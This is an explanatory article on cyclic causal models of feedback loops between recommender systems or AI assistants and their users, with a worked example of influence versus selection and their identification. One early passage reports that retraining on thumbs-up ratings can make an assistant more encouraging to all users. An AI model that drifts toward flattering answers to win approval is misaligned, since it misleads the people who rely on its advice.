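# Modelling feedback loops between AI systems and their users with cyclic causal models

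## The loop between a deployed system and its users

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts, songs or products a person sees next. AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Both adapt to people by learning from their behaviour, but they also affect that behaviour, since a person can only react to what the system has shown or said. These systems therefore help produce the data they learn from. A *deployment feedback loop* exists wherever a deployed system influences its users, whose behaviour then updates the system.

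Much of the technical work on such loops treats them as a data problem, because a system that trains on its own effects makes worse predictions. Another worry is that the loop may change what its users prefer. A feed that shows someone more and more cooking videos may have detected a love of cooking or produced one. A *preference* here means a person's lasting disposition to value or choose some things over others. A single click is evidence of a preference, but sometimes poor evidence. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that preference and behaviour cause each other, because people do what they like and also come to like what they do. A recommender that steers behaviour can then shift preferences as a side effect. Working out how large that shift is, and how to measure it, calls for causal models in which two variables may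 each cause the other.

### One round of a feed, one round of an assistant

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, watches 120 of them for five seconds or longer, and spends roughly 1.8 hours on the app.

Each time the user opens the app or runs out of videos, the phone sends a request. The system narrows a pool of billions of videos to several million candidates and computes a score for each one. The score depends on features of the video, on context such as the time of day, and on the user's *embedding*, a long list of numbers that summarises the user's tastes as inferred from past engagement. It combines predictions of several actions, such as how long the user will watch and whether they will like or share the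 video, using weights that the company sets to suit its business goals. The system sends the ten to twenty videos with the highest scores to the phone. These videos are the *exposure*, which is what the system shows or says to a user. Each video fills the screen and plays automatically, so the user has to respond to it somehow, if only by swiping it away. The platform logs the response and updates the embedding used for later requests, so the next exposure depends partly on how the user responded to the last one.

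An AI assistant and its users form the same loop through conversation. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a secure job and open a restaurant. The assistant's answer is the exposure, and the user's reaction might be a follow-up question, a thumbs-up, or an abrupt end to the conversation. The provider stores the exchange, which can then lead to updates in two places. If the assistant has a memory, software writes a note about the user ("planning to open a restaurant") and adds it to the model's input in later conversations, so advice about savings a month later takes the restaurant into account. The provider may also use ratings and conversations to train the next version of the model. If encouraging answers get more thumbs-up than sober ones, the next version will be more encouraging to all users.

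Exposure is much easier to measure for a feed, where an analyst can say that 20 of today's 400 videos were about cooking. Exposure to an assistant also includes the tone of its answers and what they leave out.

### Loops around one person and loops around everybody

In a *per-user loop*, the system adapts a person's feed or assistant memory to them. In a *shared-model loop*, the developer retrains one model on all users' data. A feed usually involves both loops at once, because each user has their own embedding but the same function turns all the embeddings into scores.

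*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives a toy example of how a shared model can hide individual differences. One user likes drama and horror films, and another likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the recommender starts both of them on drama. Both give high ratings, so the retrained recommender offers more drama, which they also rate highly. The system soon treats the two users as the same person, even though their ratings are accurate, because it has never shown them the films on which they would disagree. Random recommendations would reveal the difference within a few rounds, but nobody would want to use such a service.

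The two loops also differ in how strongly one person's behaviour feeds back to that person. One user's clicks, among hundreds of millions, barely change a shared model, so they have almost no effect on the outputs that user later receives. The whole population's clicks do shape the outputs the population later receives. This feedback complicates experiments, because much of causal inference assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect other people's outcomes. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give vaccination as a case where this assumption fails, because a vaccinated neighbour lowers one's own risk of infection. A shared model creates a similar spillover because the treatment group's reactions help retrain the model that serves the control group.

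### Influence and selection

Suppose cooking videos rise from 2% to 20% of a person's feed over three months, and the person watches more of them every week. One possible explanation is *selection*, in which the person liked cooking all along and the system improved its poor initial estimate of that interest after a few trial videos got long watch times. Another is *influence*, in which the person was indifferent to cooking at first and the videos created the taste.

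The log holds the same entries either way, with both exposure and watching going up. Timing does not distinguish the two histories, because in each one exposure comes before watching and watching comes before the next exposure. A rise in the share of shown cooking videos that the person finishes does not distinguish them either. If the videos were interchangeable, that share should stay flat with a fixed taste and rise with a growing one. But the videos differ, so a system that is getting better at picking *which* cooking videos suit this viewer will also raise the share, even if the viewer does not change.

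Economists face a version of this problem when past choices may cause later ones, or both may reflect stable differences in taste that the data do not record. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, traces the problem to James Heckman's work of 1981. Sociologists face it in friendship networks, where friends may resemble each other because they influence each other or because similar people become friends. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that observational data cannot in general separate these explanations without strong assumptions about the social process or about how well the recorded traits describe people. Recommenders are a rather extreme case, because they select items to match the user's tastes at every request.

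Even a randomised experiment may not fully settle the question. In spring 2022 the Chinese platform had 28 celebrities record short clips urging viewers to go to bed. It added a small bonus to the scores of those clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, and switched the bonus off for each person once one clip had reached their feed. Luo and colleagues found that late-night use instead rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and that use stayed higher for weeks after the bonus ended. They attribute the result to selection. On their account, the system had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and got little evidence to correct the estimate. The bonus put a celebrity clip in their feeds, which let the system correct its estimate and show them more of the content they already liked.

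Random assignment establishes that the bonus caused the extra use, but it is harder to tell whether the bonus revealed an existing taste or helped create a new one. Luo and colleagues cite the later shift in feeds toward related content as evidence of an existing taste, but a new taste would have shifted the feeds in the same direction. A single clip of under thirty seconds seems unlikely to create a lasting taste, which favours their reading, but the weeks of celebrity videos that followed might have helped create one.

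To distinguish influence from selection, a model has to represent both. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2025) surveys the mathematics that researchers have used for this. It defines a *formal interaction model* as one that specifies how a system's outputs change each user's internal state and how each user's behaviour changes the system's state. The user's state and the system's estimate of it are separate quantities, and a model in which only the estimate changes does not qualify. This excludes the model of Krauth and colleagues, whose feedback loop involves only selection because users' true tastes stay fixed while ratings accumulate and the estimate shifts.

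One example from Dean and colleagues models boredom. The viewer's internal state is an attention span, which halves at every step and then grows by the quality of the video just shown. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. If the platform halves the quality of its videos, watch time at first drops by half. If quality stays low, the attention span also shrinks and watch time eventually falls to a quarter of its original level, so a test that stopped after one step would badly underestimate the damage.

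Dean and colleagues name four uses for such models. Researchers can *specify* an interaction in enough detail to simulate it. They can *monitor* a live system by estimating the model's parameters from data to see how strong the interaction is. They can *anticipate* what would happen under another algorithm, or with users who respond differently. And they can *control* the effects through the algorithm's objective, or through the interface and the law around it. Work on recommenders has so far focused mostly on anticipating and controlling. That seems a little backwards, because a forecast of what a gentler algorithm would do to people's tastes depends on how strongly exposure changes taste now. Measuring that requires a model whose parameters can be determined from the available data.

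### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* (SCM) is a set of equations, each of which gives one variable's value in terms of its direct causes and outside influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times the meat variable (1 if there is meat on the grill, 0 if not).

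The equations differ from ordinary algebra in how they change under an *intervention*, which sets a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, the old equation for the flame no longer applies. The modeller replaces it with "flame = 1" and leaves every other equation alone. This intervention, written do(flame = 1), affects the meat but not the position of the gas knob. A randomised trial approximates an intervention, since a coin flip replaces whatever would normally decide who gets the treatment. The method relies on the other equations still holding after the change, and Wang and colleagues caution that in real systems they do not always do so. Users who learn that a platform is experimenting on their feed may start to react to it differently.

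An outcome's probability can differ greatly depending on whether an action is observed or imposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cheryl, who is low on potassium one day in five. On those days she has a 0.9 chance of eating a banana and, independently, a 0.9 chance of a migraine; on other days each chance is 0.1. She would get migraines on about 65% of the days when she ate a banana and 12% of the days when she didn't. If a coin flip decided whether she ate one, she would get migraines on 26% of days either way. In symbols, P(migraine | banana) ≈ 0.65, but P(migraine | do(banana)) = 0.26.

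The potassium shortage is a *confounder*, a common cause of the supposed cause and the supposed effect, and *confounding* is the false impression it creates. *Identification* is the question of whether ideal, unlimited data of a given kind would determine the value of an effect. If Cheryl's diary records her potassium level, she can compare days with and without a banana at the same level, see no difference, and correctly conclude that bananas do not cause her migraines. If the diary leaves potassium out, no number of entries can settle the question, because a world in which bananas do cause migraines could produce exactly the same diary. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) points out that identification also rests on assumptions that statistics usually cannot fully test, so researchers have to defend them with theory and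 other evidence.

A feed's log doesn't record users' existing taste. Taste affects both what the system shows them, because the system adapts to it, and what they watch later. Taste is also the outcome of interest, which makes the problem harder, and logs alone can mislead about it however long a period they cover.

Most causal analysis uses models without cycles, usually drawn as a *directed acyclic graph*. Each arrow in the graph runs from a cause to its effect, and no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The variables can therefore always be ordered so that each comes after its causes. Preference and exposure can't be ordered this way, because exposure shapes preference and the system adapts exposure to preference.

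The standard remedy is to split the variables by time. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020), in *Causal Diagrams*, advise a separate node for each moment. Krauth and colleagues do this for their recommender, with nodes for recommendations at step one, ratings at step one, recommendations at step two, and so on. This works if the data arrive as often as the loop repeats, but often they do not. The Chinese feed serves a typical user 400 videos a day in batches of ten to twenty, or 20 to 40 batches daily. A researcher who surveys preferences once a month would leave at least 600 rounds unmeasured between surveys.

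The alternative is a *cyclic SCM*, which keeps one variable for preference and one for exposure and lets each appear in the other's equation. Structural equations permit cycles unless an extra assumption rules them out. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) notes that acyclic equations always have exactly one solution, whereas cyclic ones may have none or several. When a cyclic model is well behaved, its solution is an equilibrium, where all the equations hold at once and the variables stop changing.

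### The running example

Two equations are enough for a small cyclic model of a video feed:

p = a·e + u

e = b·p + v

| Symbol | Meaning for the video feed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | how strongly a person is disposed toward cooking videos, compared with the average user | |
| e | how much cooking the feed shows this person, compared with the average feed | |
| a | how far one extra unit of exposure moves the preference | 0.3 |
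| b | how far the system raises exposure for one extra unit of preference | 0.8 |
| u | everything else that shapes the preference: family, friends, a new kitchen | variance 1 |
| v | everything else that shapes exposure: new uploads, promotions, chance | variance 1 |

The parameter a measures influence, and b measures selection. If a is zero, the model describes a recommender that tracks tastes without changing them, as in Krauth and colleagues. If b is zero, it describes a traditional television channel, which may change its viewers' tastes but shows everyone the same programmes. An intervention that holds exposure fixed replaces the second equation and leaves the first unchanged, so a is the effect of exposure on preference when the feed cannot react.

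The model simplifies real systems in several ways. No recommender observes p. It estimates taste from clicks and watch time, and b reduces that whole process to one number. The model also assumes that the outside influences u and v are independent, which rules out, for example, a holiday season in which people feel more like cooking and creators also upload more recipes. The values of a and b keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any real platform.

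The *loop gain* is the product of the effects around the loop, here ab = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. It is the fraction of a change that comes back after one trip around the loop. If a good dinner at a friend's house raises someone's liking for cooking by one unit, the feed shows them 0.8 units more cooking, and that exposure raises their liking by another 0.24 units.

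## Writing the loop as a causal model and solving it

A modeller can draw the loop between preference and exposure as an *unrolled* graph, with new nodes for every round, or as a cyclic one. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2022) draws the same recommender both ways. Its cyclic graph has nodes for the user, the item on display, how much the user likes it, and the user's history. The history affects which item comes next and how much the user likes it, since a tenth action film in a row may please less than the first. The item and that reaction then become part of the history. The paper unrolls the graph to estimate effects from data.

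### Unrolling the loop

In the unrolled graph of Krauth and colleagues, recommendations affect ratings, the system infers users' tastes from both, and those inferences determine the next recommendations. Users' true tastes also directly affect the ratings in every round.

The graph makes it easy to see why raw ratings mislead. Someone who loves cooking rates the first cooking videos highly, so the system predicts a taste for cooking and sends more of them. The people who receive the next cooking video are therefore mostly people who were going to like it anyway. True taste is a confounder here, like Cheryl's potassium level, and the log does not record it. But the log can record the system's own predictions, and in this graph taste affects recommendations only by way of those predictions. Among users with the same prediction, who gets the video is a matter of chance. An analyst can therefore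 compare users at each level of the prediction and average the results:

P(rating | do(show video)) = sum over predictions of P(rating | video shown, prediction) × P(prediction)

Suppose the system predicts that 500 users like cooking and another 500 do not. It shows a new cooking video to each person in the first group with probability 0.8 and to each person in the second with probability 0.2. The first group would give the video an average of 4 stars and the second an average of 2. The system receives about 400 ratings from the first group and 100 from the second. Their average is 3.6, but the average across all 1,000 people would be 3. Krauth and colleagues' estimator corrects for this by weighting each rating by one over the probability that the system would show the video to that person. Each rating from the first group counts 1.25 times and each from the second counts 5 times, so each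 group contributes the equivalent of 500 ratings and the weighted average is 3.

The method requires *positivity*, meaning that every recommendation must have some chance of being made, whatever the system has predicted. Many recommenders violate this by never showing a person the same item twice. In those cases, Krauth and colleagues substitute the same user's rating of the same item from another round. In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, their full method cut the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier correction cut it to 1.90.

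Using ratings from other rounds requires assuming that a recommendation has the same effect on a person's rating whenever it is made. This simplification is reasonable if the goal is to recommend better films, but it rules out the possibility that recommendations change people's tastes. If watching cooking videos between January and March makes someone fonder of cooking, their March rating is a poor substitute for their January one. Krauth and colleagues point out that their method could allow tastes to vary over time, but in the extension they sketch, taste depends on the date and not on what the system has shown.

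To represent influence, the unrolled graph needs a new taste node in each round, with an arrow into it from earlier recommendations. Weighting still works in principle, because the platform knows the probability of each recommendation and can multiply them to get the probability of a whole sequence. But these products become tiny. A user with a 0.2 chance of being shown a cooking video in each round has about a one in ten million chance of being shown ten in a row, so a user who was shown ten would count as ten million people in the weighted data. Even then, the analysis would estimate how exposure changes later ratings, not how it changes preferences.

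### From differential equations to a cycle

A cyclic model leaves out the individual rounds and describes the state the process settles into. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, show that the model's equations can describe how an intervention on some variables changes the values at which the others settle. The equations therefore need not mean that two variables cause each other at the same moment.

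The derivation starts from differential equations, which give each variable's rate of change. For the video feed these might be:

rate of change of p = r·(a·e + u − p)

rate of change of e = s·(b·p + v − e)

Here r and s are positive numbers that set how fast taste and exposure change. Taste drifts toward the level that exposure and outside influences would sustain, and exposure drifts toward the amount the system would choose for someone with that taste. At rest both rates of change are zero, so both brackets are zero, which gives the two equations of the running example, p = a·e + u and e = b·p + v.

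Mooij and colleagues label each resting equation with the variable whose rate of change it came from. The label is needed because e = b·p + v, as plain algebra, could just as well be an equation for p, and an experimenter who takes control of the feed needs to know which equation to replace. The intervention do(e = 2) replaces the equation labelled e and leaves the one labelled p alone. Mooij and colleagues also prove that intervening in the differential equations and then letting the system settle gives the same answer as writing down the resting equations first and intervening in those.

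The proof requires the system to settle at a single resting state from any starting point, and each variable to settle when an experimenter holds its causes fixed. Mooij and colleagues give a standard model of rabbits and wolves as an example that fails these conditions. The two populations rise and fall in turn around a resting point without getting closer to it, so equations for that point would describe a state that the populations never reach. Mooij and colleagues also consider only systems without randomness. In the running example, this means that u and v differ between people but stay constant for each person while the loop settles. Bongers and colleagues provide the general theory in which such outside influences are random.

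The result does not depend on the speeds r and s. A feed that reacts within minutes and one that takes months have the same structural equations if they settle at the same equilibrium, so a cyclic SCM contains no information about how long settling takes.

To model a real recommender this way, we first need to derive its differential equations. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, do this for an algorithm that learns by trial and error and treats users' tastes as fixed, even though its recommendations pull those tastes toward them. They approximate the random interaction between the algorithm and its users with a differential equation for its average long-run behaviour, then study the equation's equilibria. Under some conditions the algorithm still learns what its users like, but algorithms that rarely try anything new can polarise tastes.

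### Which model suits which data

Mooij and colleagues recommend the dynamic description when measurements come often enough to follow the movement, and the structural one when the system settles quickly compared with the gap between measurements, or when the data are a single snapshot. Applied to feeds and assistants, that gives roughly the following:

| Data | Time scale | Model |
|---|---|---|
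| A log of every request, with the probability of each recommendation | The log covers every round | Unrolled graph |
| One survey of tastes per person, plus average exposure over recent weeks | The loop settled well before the survey, and outside influences have been steady | Cyclic SCM |
| Several surveys while tastes are still moving | The loop takes months to settle | Differential equations or another model of change over time |

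A loop settles only as fast as its slowest part. A feed can adapt within a day, but users' lasting tastes probably take weeks or months to change, so fast software doesn't justify assuming that the loop has reached equilibrium. The loop through an AI assistant's shared model is often easy to unroll over time, because the provider releases only a few new versions a year and each version can have its own node.

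### Solving the running example

To solve the two equations, substitute the second into the first:

p = a·(b·p + v) + u

Collecting the terms in p gives:

p = (u + a·v) / (1 − ab)

e = (v + b·u) / (1 − ab)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, the loop gain ab is 0.24 and the factor 1/(1 − ab) is 1.316. The good dinner that raised someone's liking for cooking by one unit raises it by 1.316 units in total. The first trip around the loop adds 0.24 to the original unit, the second adds 0.0576, and so on, until the sum approaches 1.316. The person's feed ends up with 1.053 more units of cooking.

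The parameter a (0.3 here) is the *open-loop effect*, the effect of exposure on preference when preference cannot change exposure. An experimenter could measure it by setting everyone's share of cooking videos directly.

The *closed-loop effect* is the effect of an added push on exposure while the system goes on adapting. For example, a bonus in the scores of cooking videos could change the second equation to e = b·p + v + 1. Preference then rises by a/(1 − ab), or 0.395, because the extra videos strengthen the taste and the stronger taste brings still more videos. Exposure rises by 1.316 units in total, and each unit still adds 0.3 to preference, which gives the same 0.395. A company needs the 0.395 figure to predict what a permanent bonus will do to its users, while a psychologist studying how easily videos change people needs the 0.3.

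A platform can also replace the recommender's rule, which in the model means changing b, how strongly exposure follows preference. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) calls this kind of change a *soft intervention*, one that alters the numbers or the form of an equation but keeps the same variables in it. The paper's example is moving a bathtub to the moon, where weaker gravity changes how much pressure a given depth of water exerts.

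| Intervention | Exposure equation afterwards | Resulting preference |
|---|---|---|
| Hold exposure one unit higher | e = constant | Rises by 0.3 for everyone |
| Add a push of one unit | e = 0.8·p + v + 1 | Rises by 0.395 for everyone |
| Halve the recommender's responsiveness | e = 0.4·p + v | Falls from 1.316 to 1.136 if u = 1 and v = 0; rises from −1.316 to −1.136 if u = −1 and v = 0 |

In the last row, unlike the others, the effect depends on the person. A less responsive recommender brings enthusiasts and sceptics closer together but does not change the average preference. The standard deviation of preference across users falls from 1.37 when b = 0.8 to 1.19 when b = 0.4 and 1.04 when b = 0. An experiment that compared only average preferences under two recommender rules would find no effect, even though stronger personalisation had pushed people apart.

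### Solvability and stability

All of these calculations divide by 1 − ab, so they fail when ab = 1. Bongers and colleagues call an SCM *uniquely solvable* if its equations have exactly one solution for every value of the outside influences, except for a set of values with total probability zero. A linear model is uniquely solvable if the matrix I − B has an inverse, where B contains the effects of the variables on one another and I is the identity matrix. For a loop of two variables, this means that ab must not equal 1.

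If a = 0.5 and b = 2, substitution gives p = p + u + 0.5·v. This equation has no solution unless u + 0.5·v = 0, in which case every value of p is a solution. In the feed, each disturbance returns at full strength after every round, so the preference of a person with u = 1 and v = 0 grows by one unit each round and never settles.

A solution can also exist without the process ever reaching it. A resting point is *stable* if the system returns to it after a disturbance, which depends on how the variables move. Suppose a = −1.5 and b = 1, as for a viewer who quickly tires of cooking and a feed that follows taste closely. With u = 1 and v = 0, the only solution is p = 0.4 and e = 0.4. Now suppose the two take turns, with the feed matching the current taste and the taste then responding in full to the new feed. Starting from zero, preference goes to 1, then −0.5, then 1.75, then −1.625. Each value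 is 1.5 times as far from 0.4 as the last, on the opposite side, because ab = −1.5. Repeatedly retraining a model is also a step-by-step adjustment, so it can fail to converge for the same reason.

If taste moves only halfway toward its new level in each round, the same viewer goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.375, then 0.406, and soon settles at 0.4. The structural equations are identical in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell from them whether the system reaches the solution. If taste adjusts turn by turn in full steps, the loop gain must lie between −1 and 1 for the system to settle there. With the gradual differential equations above, the gain only has to be below 1.

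Skipping this check can produce absurd results. If ab = 1.5, the equations have a unique solution and the factor 1/(1 − ab) is −2. By that solution, a good dinner that initially raises someone's liking for cooking by one unit would leave it two units lower. In fact, their liking would keep growing without limit, moving further from the solution.

An intervention can also turn a solvable model into one with no solution. The following equations adapt an example from Bongers and colleagues. Suppose taste follows exposure one for one, and the feed follows taste one for one but has a diversity rule, m, that cuts back whatever the user likes:

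p = e + u

e = p + m + v

m = −p + w

The diversity rule cancels the feed's response to taste, and the model has the unique solution e = v + w and p = u + v + w. If an experimenter instead fixes the rule at m = 1, the first two equations require 1 + u + v = 0, which is almost never true. Otherwise the model has no solution, and taste and exposure keep changing each other without limit. In the model without the diversity rule, no intervention can remove the solution if ab differs from 1, since holding either variable fixed cuts the only loop. For larger models, Bongers and colleagues prove that the model still has a unique solution after any intervention if every subset of its equations has a unique solution whatever the values of the remaining variables.

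### When history decides where the loop settles

The running example has one resting point, so two people with the same u and v end up with the same taste, whatever taste they started with. Nonlinear equations can have several resting points, and the one a person reaches can then depend on the past, which is called *path dependence*.

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) analyses a model in which people move toward content they like and away from content they dislike. The model represents a person's preferences and each item as unit vectors, whose directions stand for mixtures of themes or genres. The person's affinity for an item runs from 1, when the two vectors point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. After each recommendation, the model multiplies the item's vector by the affinity and a step size, adds the result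 to the preference vector, and rescales the sum to length one.

If the recommender repeatedly shows the same item, anyone with a positive initial affinity ends up at 1, and anyone with a negative one ends up at −1. Suppose two people start almost alike, with affinities of 0.1 and −0.1, and the step size is 0.1. After 24 recommendations of the same item, their affinities are about 0.70 and −0.70, and after 50 they are 0.996 and −0.996.

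A cyclic SCM with two solutions does not determine which one a person will reach. Blom and colleagues note that the standard SCM framework cannot handle some systems whose resting state depends on their starting point, and that these systems need extra equations for the initial conditions. An analyst who overlooks this and fits one straight line to people at both solutions will get an average of two very different outcomes that fits neither group.

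Path dependence tends to show up when a temporary push has a permanent effect. In the running example, the effect of a month-long bonus fades once the bonus ends. But in Dean and Morgenstern's model, a push that moves someone's affinity from −0.1 to 0.1 permanently changes where they end up, provided the same recommendations continue. An experiment on the social network X may have found a real case, since switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off did not have opposite effects.

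Consumption can also get stuck while taste stays the same. Xu and colleagues model a recommender that suggests items only from categories in a user's recent history. A user who follows only its suggestions eventually has a recent history from a single category and can then never leave it. This can happen with any category, depending on the user's early choices and luck. But a user who sometimes picks something outside the recommendations can always leave. A history made up entirely of cooking videos might therefore show only that the person never searched for anything else.

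### When the system cancels the evidence

Some systems respond to a lasting change and then return to exactly where they were. Blom and Mooij (2021) study this behaviour, known as *perfect adaptation*, in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* and illustrate it with a bathtub. Water flows in from the tap at a constant rate and out through the drain. Widening the drain increases the outflow at first, but the water level then drops, which lowers the pressure and slows the outflow until it equals the inflow again. At rest, the outflow does not depend on the size of the drain, even though the size of the drain directly affects it.

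A recommender can hide a change in taste in the same way. Suppose clicks on cooking videos are c = p + 0.5·e, and the recommender adjusts exposure until clicks reach a target of 2. For someone with preference p = 1, exposure e settles at 2. If that person's preference rises to 1.4, clicks jump to 2.4, and the recommender reduces exposure until it settles at 1.2 and clicks return to 2. An analyst who compares clicks before the change with clicks after the adjustment sees no difference.

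Exposure does carry information about preference here, but the correlation between them has the opposite sign from exposure's causal effect. Suppose that exposure still raises preference by 0.3 per unit and that people differ in their outside influences u. Someone with u = 0.4 settles at p = 1 and e = 2, while someone with u = 1.04 settles at p = 1.4 and e = 1.2. Across users, more exposure always goes with a weaker preference, so a naive analyst would conclude that cooking videos put people off cooking.

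The trouble arises because, at rest, each equation determines the other's variable. The recommender's rule says that exposure stops changing when c = 2. This condition does not contain exposure, so it determines clicks instead. The click equation then determines how much exposure is needed to hit the target. Such a system fails Mooij and colleagues' conditions, because if an experimenter held clicks at 1.8, the recommender would go on raising exposure forever. Blom and Mooij show that this can mislead software for *causal discovery*, which infers the direction of arrows from patterns of statistical independence. They suggest it as one reason why such software, applied to data on proteins in cells, has found arrows that point the opposite way from what biologists expect.

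How often recommenders do this depends on their goals. Cutting exposure when a taste grows would not help a system maximise clicks, but a rule that holds some quantity at a set level, such as a cap on repetitive content, could lead to such cuts. One warning sign is a measure that stays suspiciously constant while exposure varies widely. Another is a measure that jumps briefly after a sudden change and then returns to its old level, which only frequent measurements would catch.

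### Before the loop has settled

Most experiments on feeds last weeks, which may be too short for an equilibrium model to apply. Suppose the feed reacts at once but taste changes slowly, taking six weeks to cover half the distance to its new level when exposure is held fixed. Inside the loop, the growing taste brings more exposure, which raises the level taste is moving toward. Covering half the distance then takes 7.9 weeks, longer by the same factor of 1.316.

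| Weeks after a one-unit push begins | Rise in preference |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.20 |
| 26 | 0.35 |
| Final value | 0.395 |

Anyone who treated the result of a four-week study as the closed-loop effect would report less than a third of the true value. Early results are not always too small, though. With perfect adaptation, the final response is zero, so the early response is larger. The simplest way to check whether the loop has settled is to measure more than once. If the estimated effect depends on the week of the survey, the loop has not settled.

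Some loops never settle, because people move house, fall in love and change jobs, and creators upload new videos every day, so u and v keep changing. If u and v change slowly compared with the time the loop needs to settle, preference and exposure stay close to a moving equilibrium, and the cyclic SCM is still a fair approximation. If they change quickly, preference and exposure don't stay close to equilibrium, so the cyclic SCM no longer describes them.

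*Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Boeken and Mooij, 2024; revised and extended in 2026) offers an alternative for such cases by treating the whole path of a variable over a period as a single object. One equation turns the path of exposure, together with random shocks, into the path of preference, and another turns the path of preference into the path of exposure. The graph still has a cycle, but each path depends only on earlier values of the other. The equations therefore have exactly one solution for any finite period, given limits on how sharply the variables can react. When ab = 1, there is no resting point, but the equations can still be solved, and the steady climb is the solution.

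Interventions in these models can be schedules, such as a feed with 20% cooking videos in January and 2% from February on. Boeken and Mooij also define an operation that turns a continuous model into one for observations at chosen times, which suits a study that surveys people once a month. But the analyst has to estimate more from the data. Besides a and b, a model of the feed would need values for the speeds r and s and for the size of the random shocks, and a single survey of each person gives no information about speed.

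## What data from a settled loop can identify

Suppose a researcher surveys many users about how much they like cooking and looks up how much cooking their feeds have shown them over the past month. The loop has settled, and both measurements are exact. The researcher wants to know *a*, the effect of exposure on preference when the feed cannot react, which is 0.3 in the running example. No amount of such data can identify *a* without either an extra assumption or a source of variation from outside the loop.

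### Why regression gives the wrong answer

A natural first attempt is to regress preference on exposure, which means fitting the straight line that best predicts preference from exposure. The slope of that line is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of exposure. In the running example, where both outside influences have variance 1, this comes to:

slope = (a + b) / (1 + b²) = 1.1 / 1.64 = 0.67

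The estimate is more than twice the true effect because it includes selection as well as influence. With no influence (a = 0), the slope would still be 0.49. If a were −0.8, meaning that cooking videos strongly put people off cooking, the slope would be zero because selection would exactly offset the influence.

Economists call this error *simultaneity bias*. Trygve Haavelmo analysed it in 1943 for systems of equations that hold at the same time. In a market, for example, the price affects how much people buy, and their purchases affect the price. A line fitted to past prices and quantities therefore doesn't show how either buyers or sellers respond to price.

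A larger sample only makes the researcher more confident in the wrong estimate. Recording some of the other influences on taste reduces the error a little. If the survey also asked about family, friends and kitchens, and the answers accounted for half the variance of u, comparing people with the same answers would lower the estimate to 0.53. The estimate would reach 0.3 only if the survey captured every influence on taste other than the feed.

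### Different loops with identical data

The researcher could correct the bias if b were known, but the data don't determine b either. Every model in this table produces a variance of 1.887 for preference, a variance of 2.839 for exposure, and a covariance of 1.904:

| a (influence) | b (selection) | Variance of u | Variance of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.171 | 4.501 | 0.967 |
| 0 | 1.009 | 1.887 | 0.917 |
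| 0.3 (the truth) | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.519 | 0.693 | 1.372 |
| 0.671 | 0 | 0.610 | 2.839 |

In the second row, the feed has no influence on taste but tracks it more closely than the real feed does. In the last row, the feed does not respond to taste, and its influence on taste accounts for the whole association. If the outside influences are Gaussian, meaning they follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the variances and the covariance describe the data completely, so no statistical test can tell these models apart.

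The data can't determine all four of the model's unknowns (a, b and the variances of u and v) because they provide only three numbers: the variance of preference, the variance of exposure and the covariance between them. The average preference and average exposure don't help, because each comes with its own unknown baseline.

*Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) proves that larger loops have the same problem. The paper studies systems whose parts respond to each other until they settle, such as competing firms or interacting populations. Its theorem covers a group of variables that can all affect one another, receive no arrows from outside the group, and have independent Gaussian outside influences. For almost every such model, there is another stable model with the same covariances but a different effect of one variable on another. In one of the paper's three-variable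 examples, the same effect is 0.218 in one model and −1.352 in the other.

The shortfall grows with the size of the loop. A group of m variables has m(m + 1)/2 variances and covariances, but the model has m² unknowns. The researcher is one equation short with two variables and 45 short with ten, such as preference and exposure for each of five related topics.

An assumption can replace a missing equation. If the researcher assumed that u and v had the same variance, only two solutions would remain. One is the truth, and the other has a = 1.68 and b = 2.18, which gives a loop gain of 3.67, too high for the loop to have settled. But whether the variances are equal depends on the units. Ni (2026) points out in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that rescaling a variable changes its noise variance without changing the causal relationships. Halving the scale of the taste survey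 would divide the variance of u by four, and nobody knows which scale is the natural one for measuring a love of cooking.

Another candidate is a = b, meaning that influence and selection are equally strong. Dadgostari and Nazemi show that the payoffs in some games justify this kind of symmetry. Nothing suggests that it holds between a person and a feed, and in the running example it would give 0.51.

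Under the weaker assumptions that neither effect is negative and the loop gain is below 1, a must lie between 0 and 0.67. The regression slope is therefore an upper limit on the influence, but the influence could still be zero.

### Instruments inside a loop

An *instrument* is a source of variation that moves exposure and affects preference in no other way. Suppose the platform adds a bonus to the scores of cooking videos in some cities, for reasons unrelated to local tastes, and the bonus amounts to a push of one unit. Once the loop has settled, exposure in those cities is 1.316 units higher than elsewhere and preference is 0.395 higher. The difference in preference is the closed-loop effect, and dividing it by the difference in exposure gives the open-loop effect:

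0.395 / 1.316 = 0.3

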